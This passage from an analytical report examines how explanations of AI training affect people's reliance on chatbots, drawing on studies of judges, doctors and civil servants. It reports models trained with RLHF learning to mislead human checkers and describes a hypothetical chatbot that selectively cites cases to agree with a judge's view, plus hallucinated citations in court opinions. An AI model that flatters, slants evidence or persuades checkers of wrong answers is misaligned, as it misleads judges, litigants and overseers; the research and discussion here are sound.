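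No known study has given people different accounts of safety training or fine-tuning and then measured how far they relied on AI. Such an experiment could show one group the English judiciary's definition of alignment, which mentions only de-biasing, and another group WHO's explanation that RLHF trains for how much people will value a response, while a third group read neither. All three groups would then check AI-written summaries containing planted faults, including invented cases, flattery and one-sided selection.

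Judges would be difficult subjects for this experiment because there are few of them. If 30% of one group caught a fault and 40% of another did, researchers would need about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming each person checked one summary. A recent survey counted 1,738 serving US federal judges in the main types of court, and 22% of those it approached replied. At that rate, inviting all of them would produce about 390 participants, enough for only one group. Giving each judge several summaries would reduce the number needed, and law clerks could also take part.

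### Judging an answer by how it reads

People usually have to judge a chatbot's answer from its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people do this. Across several experiments, 301 people each read 40 questions and an LLM's answers, usually with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal probabilities, which users don't normally see.

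For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the ordinary explanations gave the right answer the higher probability only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The explanations therefore conveyed very little of the useful information in the models' probabilities about which answers to doubt.

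Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A reader who knew that preference training can favour long answers would have a reason not to trust an answer more because of its length, though the study didn't test whether knowing this helps. Citations may have a similar effect. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* refers to research in which citations raised people's trust even when they gave the answer little support.

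In the multiple-choice experiments, people also had to answer the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Agreeing with a model can be sensible when you know less than it does, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that people trust it too much. The models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, are now old.

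### Professionals given bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have prompted doubt. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of it in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as their usual sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

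The flawed advice made the doctors less accurate. Those with unaltered advice put the correct diagnosis first 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice, a difference of 18.3 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the doctors with flawed advice were still right in about 62% of those cases.

Half the cases in that group contained a planted error, far more than a doctor would expect from a good chatbot. That could make the result too pessimistic, but doctors may be less alert when serious errors are rare than when they meet three in an hour. All the doctors had received the 20 hours of training, so the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it didn't fully protect them from the chatbot's errors.

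*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports an experiment that predates office chatbots. The researchers gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts, along with a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. They were also no more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, although members of the Dutch public had been in an earlier round.

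Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a scandal may explain the difference. Dutch authorities had used an algorithm that helped them wrongly accuse thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, with discriminatory results, and the scandal was in the news shortly before the civil servants took part. If they are right, learning about a specific kind of failure made people watch for it. But the experiment didn't vary what the civil servants knew about the scandal, and a number from an algorithm is less persuasive than a fluent page of reasons.

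### What judges check for

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey emailed to a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025, of whom 112 replied. Just over 60% of those who replied had used an AI tool in judicial work, but only 22.4% used one at least weekly. They mainly used AI for legal research, and they used specialist legal products more than general chatbots. A third allowed their staff to use AI, a fifth formally banned it, and about a quarter had no official policy. Only 39% recalled the court administration offering any training. Judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply, so the figures are approximate.

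The judges' comments suggest they mostly worry about invented material. One insists that staff verify everything, and treats citing a hallucinated case as "a terminable offense". Another would like to use the AI tools in the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw "because I can trust them to find real cases". Only one of the comments on AI's potential for the courts mentions that AI tends to please the person asking. A few describe other problems, such as an AI summary of a transcript that included a witness who had never testified. Jaitley and colleagues asked mainly about use, training, policy and attitudes, so a judge who knew about sycophancy may not have mentioned it.

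Two federal judges had recently shown why their colleagues were worried. On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals's court in New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities case against CorMedix. According to Senator Grassley (2025), who questioned Neals about it, defence lawyers complained that it contained statements wrongly attributed to their clients, quotations that were not in the cited decisions, and wrong outcomes for some cases. Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and that the court had mistakenly issued an early draft before the usual review.

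Three weeks after the CorMedix opinion, Judge Henry Wingate's court in Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order that a clerk had drafted with help from Perplexity, an AI search tool. Wingate (2025) also says the court issued the draft without its normal review, which he blames on "a lapse in human oversight". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that, between them, the CorMedix opinion and Wingate's order misquoted state law, named people unconnected to the case and attributed false quotations to defendants.

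These cases are weak evidence that mistaken beliefs about alignment cause overreliance. Neither judge blamed a misunderstanding of how the tools work, and both already had a review process that would probably have caught the errors if anyone had used it. In both cases, the parties found the errors.

The judges' remedies target the same kind of error. Neals issued a written policy against using AI for research and drafting, which he had previously banned only by word of mouth. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, and his staff print every cited case and attach it to the final version. Printing the cases should stop invented ones, and should also expose a misstated outcome if somebody reads the printout.

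### If a person checks everything

On 31 July 2025, the US federal judiciary issued interim guidance on AI, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) describes as "general, non-technical suggestions". The guidance recommends that people independently verify everything AI produces and reminds them that they are accountable for work they do with its help.

There is a good case for leaving out the technical explanation. An invented citation is wrong whether pretraining, preference training or a careless prompt caused it, and a clerk can detect it without knowing the cause. Explanations of training also go out of date, as the English guidance shows. A rule to check everything still works after developers change their methods, and it is short enough for a busy judge to remember. If everyone followed it, a wrong definition of alignment in the glossary would do no harm, because no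 error would get past the check.

That argument works for errors a clerk can see in the text. Suppose a judge is considering whether a claim was filed too late. Her clerk tells a chatbot that she is inclined to dismiss it and asks for a summary of the case law. Of the 40 relevant decisions, 20 favour dismissal and 20 favour letting the claim go ahead. The chatbot cites 20 of the 40, 16 for dismissal and four against.

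The clerk looks up all 20 cited cases. They are all real, and the summary quotes them accurately and gives their outcomes correctly, so he reports that he found no errors. But the summary leaves out 16 of the 20 decisions that help the claimant and only four of those that help the defendant. Printing the cited cases would not reveal these omissions.

A clerk who knew that training can make a model agree with its user would have a reason to run another check. He could ask again without mentioning the judge's view, then a third time stating the opposite view. If the last answer cited 16 cases for the claimant, he would know that the chatbot was following the prompt. The extra questions would take a few minutes and give him a list of missing cases to read.

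A defender of the simple rule could reply that the first clerk didn't really verify the summary, because independent verification would mean researching the question from scratch. They could add that the claimant's lawyer should have cited the missing decisions anyway. But if the clerk has to repeat all the research, the chatbot saves him very little time. In practice he will check only some things, based on what he expects to go wrong. The claimant's lawyer is a better safeguard, but many claimants don't have one.

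Training can also make people's checks of a model's answers less reliable. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes experiments in which people checked whether a model's answers were correct, both before and after the model was trained with RLHF. The training made people more likely to approve the answers but did not necessarily make the answers more accurate.

| Task and reward used in training | Wrong answers people accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers people accepted after RLHF |
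|---|---|---|
| Question answering, reward for that task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Question answering, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, a checker who received 100 wrong answers would have caught 59 of them before the training and 35 after it, probably because the training also rewarded persuasive mistakes. When the researchers used a more accurate reward, the model misled people much less often. Commercial developers now use better rewards than these for many tasks, so the figures may not apply to a current chatbot. But they are evidence against the idea that human checking works equally well however a model was trained.

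People are probably more likely to notice errors they have learned to expect than other errors. The machine video and the Dutch scandal are both consistent with this. A direct test would have clerks read different warnings, then compare how often they catch invented cases and one-sided selection.

### "It only predicts the next word"

Guidance can also make people expect too little of chatbots. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary still tells English judges that chatbots don't produce convincing legal analysis, and Baker and Hobart describe them to American judges as systems that predict text. A reader might conclude that a chatbot isn't worth consulting.

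Doctors have sometimes made too little use of a capable model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which doctors who could use an LLM did not diagnose cases significantly better than doctors with only their usual resources. The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so those with access could have gained much more from it than they did. Low expectations of the model may have been one reason, but the doctors may also have asked poor questions or found it hard to abandon their first idea.

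Calling an LLM a machine does not by itself seem to discourage people from relying on it. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, people who watched the video presenting LLMs as machines relied on Theta about as much as everyone else. Compared with people who had watched nothing, they also felt more positive about LLMs (4.98 versus 4.48 out of 7) and more confident that they could get LLMs to do what they wanted. The English judiciary's claim that chatbots reason badly seems more likely to discourage judges than a correct explanation of how chatbots generate text.

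Many federal judges avoid AI, but that doesn't prove they underuse it. In the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, 38.4% said they had never used any of the listed tools for work. Some gave reasons that have little to do with how well the tools perform, such as fear that young lawyers will stop learning to research and write. A judge who reads everything herself may lose some time without making worse decisions.

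Someone who thinks of a chatbot only as a predictor of text may also misread its failures. Suppose a landlord and a tenant each describe their dispute to the same chatbot, and it tells each of them that they have a strong case. The tenant attaches the answer to a court filing. A judge who sees only that answer might treat it as a rough guide to what most legal writing would say about the dispute. If she knew that preference training can reward agreement, she would want to know how the tenant had put the question.

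### Does teaching people about training help?

Teaching can improve people's knowledge of AI without changing how they use it. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested LLMimic, an exercise in which people play the part of an LLM in training. The 141 people who did the exercise rated their AI literacy at 55.22 on average, compared with 51.44 for the 133 people in a comparison group. But trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 with the exercise and from 4.91 to 4.54 without it. The researchers suggest this was because both groups had learned about AI's limitations. If so, a plain warning reduced trust about as much as a lesson on training did. Lower trust also doesn't necessarily mean better judgment, since people may trust correct answers less as well as wrong ones.

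Knowing more about AI may make people think it helps them more. In *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026), students who relied more on LLMs tended to believe that LLMs made their writing more original, and this link was slightly stronger among students with higher AI literacy. But the link between depending on LLMs and feeling more capable was weaker among these students. Both differences were tiny, each explaining less than 1% of the variation between students. The study measured students' opinions only once, so it can't show that literacy caused either difference.

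Information about a particular answer may help more than general lessons. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a low-probability answer, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers were no more accurate, probably because they didn't know enough about the subject to replace an answer they doubted. A judge or doctor can look up an answer they doubt, so better warnings might help professionals more than they helped these participants.

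Teachers and trainers can't find out whether a course has worked by asking people if AI misled them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* tested 185 medical students before and after they used AI on a diagnosis. Accuracy improved for 65 and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so they could tell that it had changed their answers but couldn't reliably tell whether the change was for the better. A hospital or court would learn more about its training by giving staff AI-written work with known faults, including invented sources, slant and flattery, and counting how many they find.
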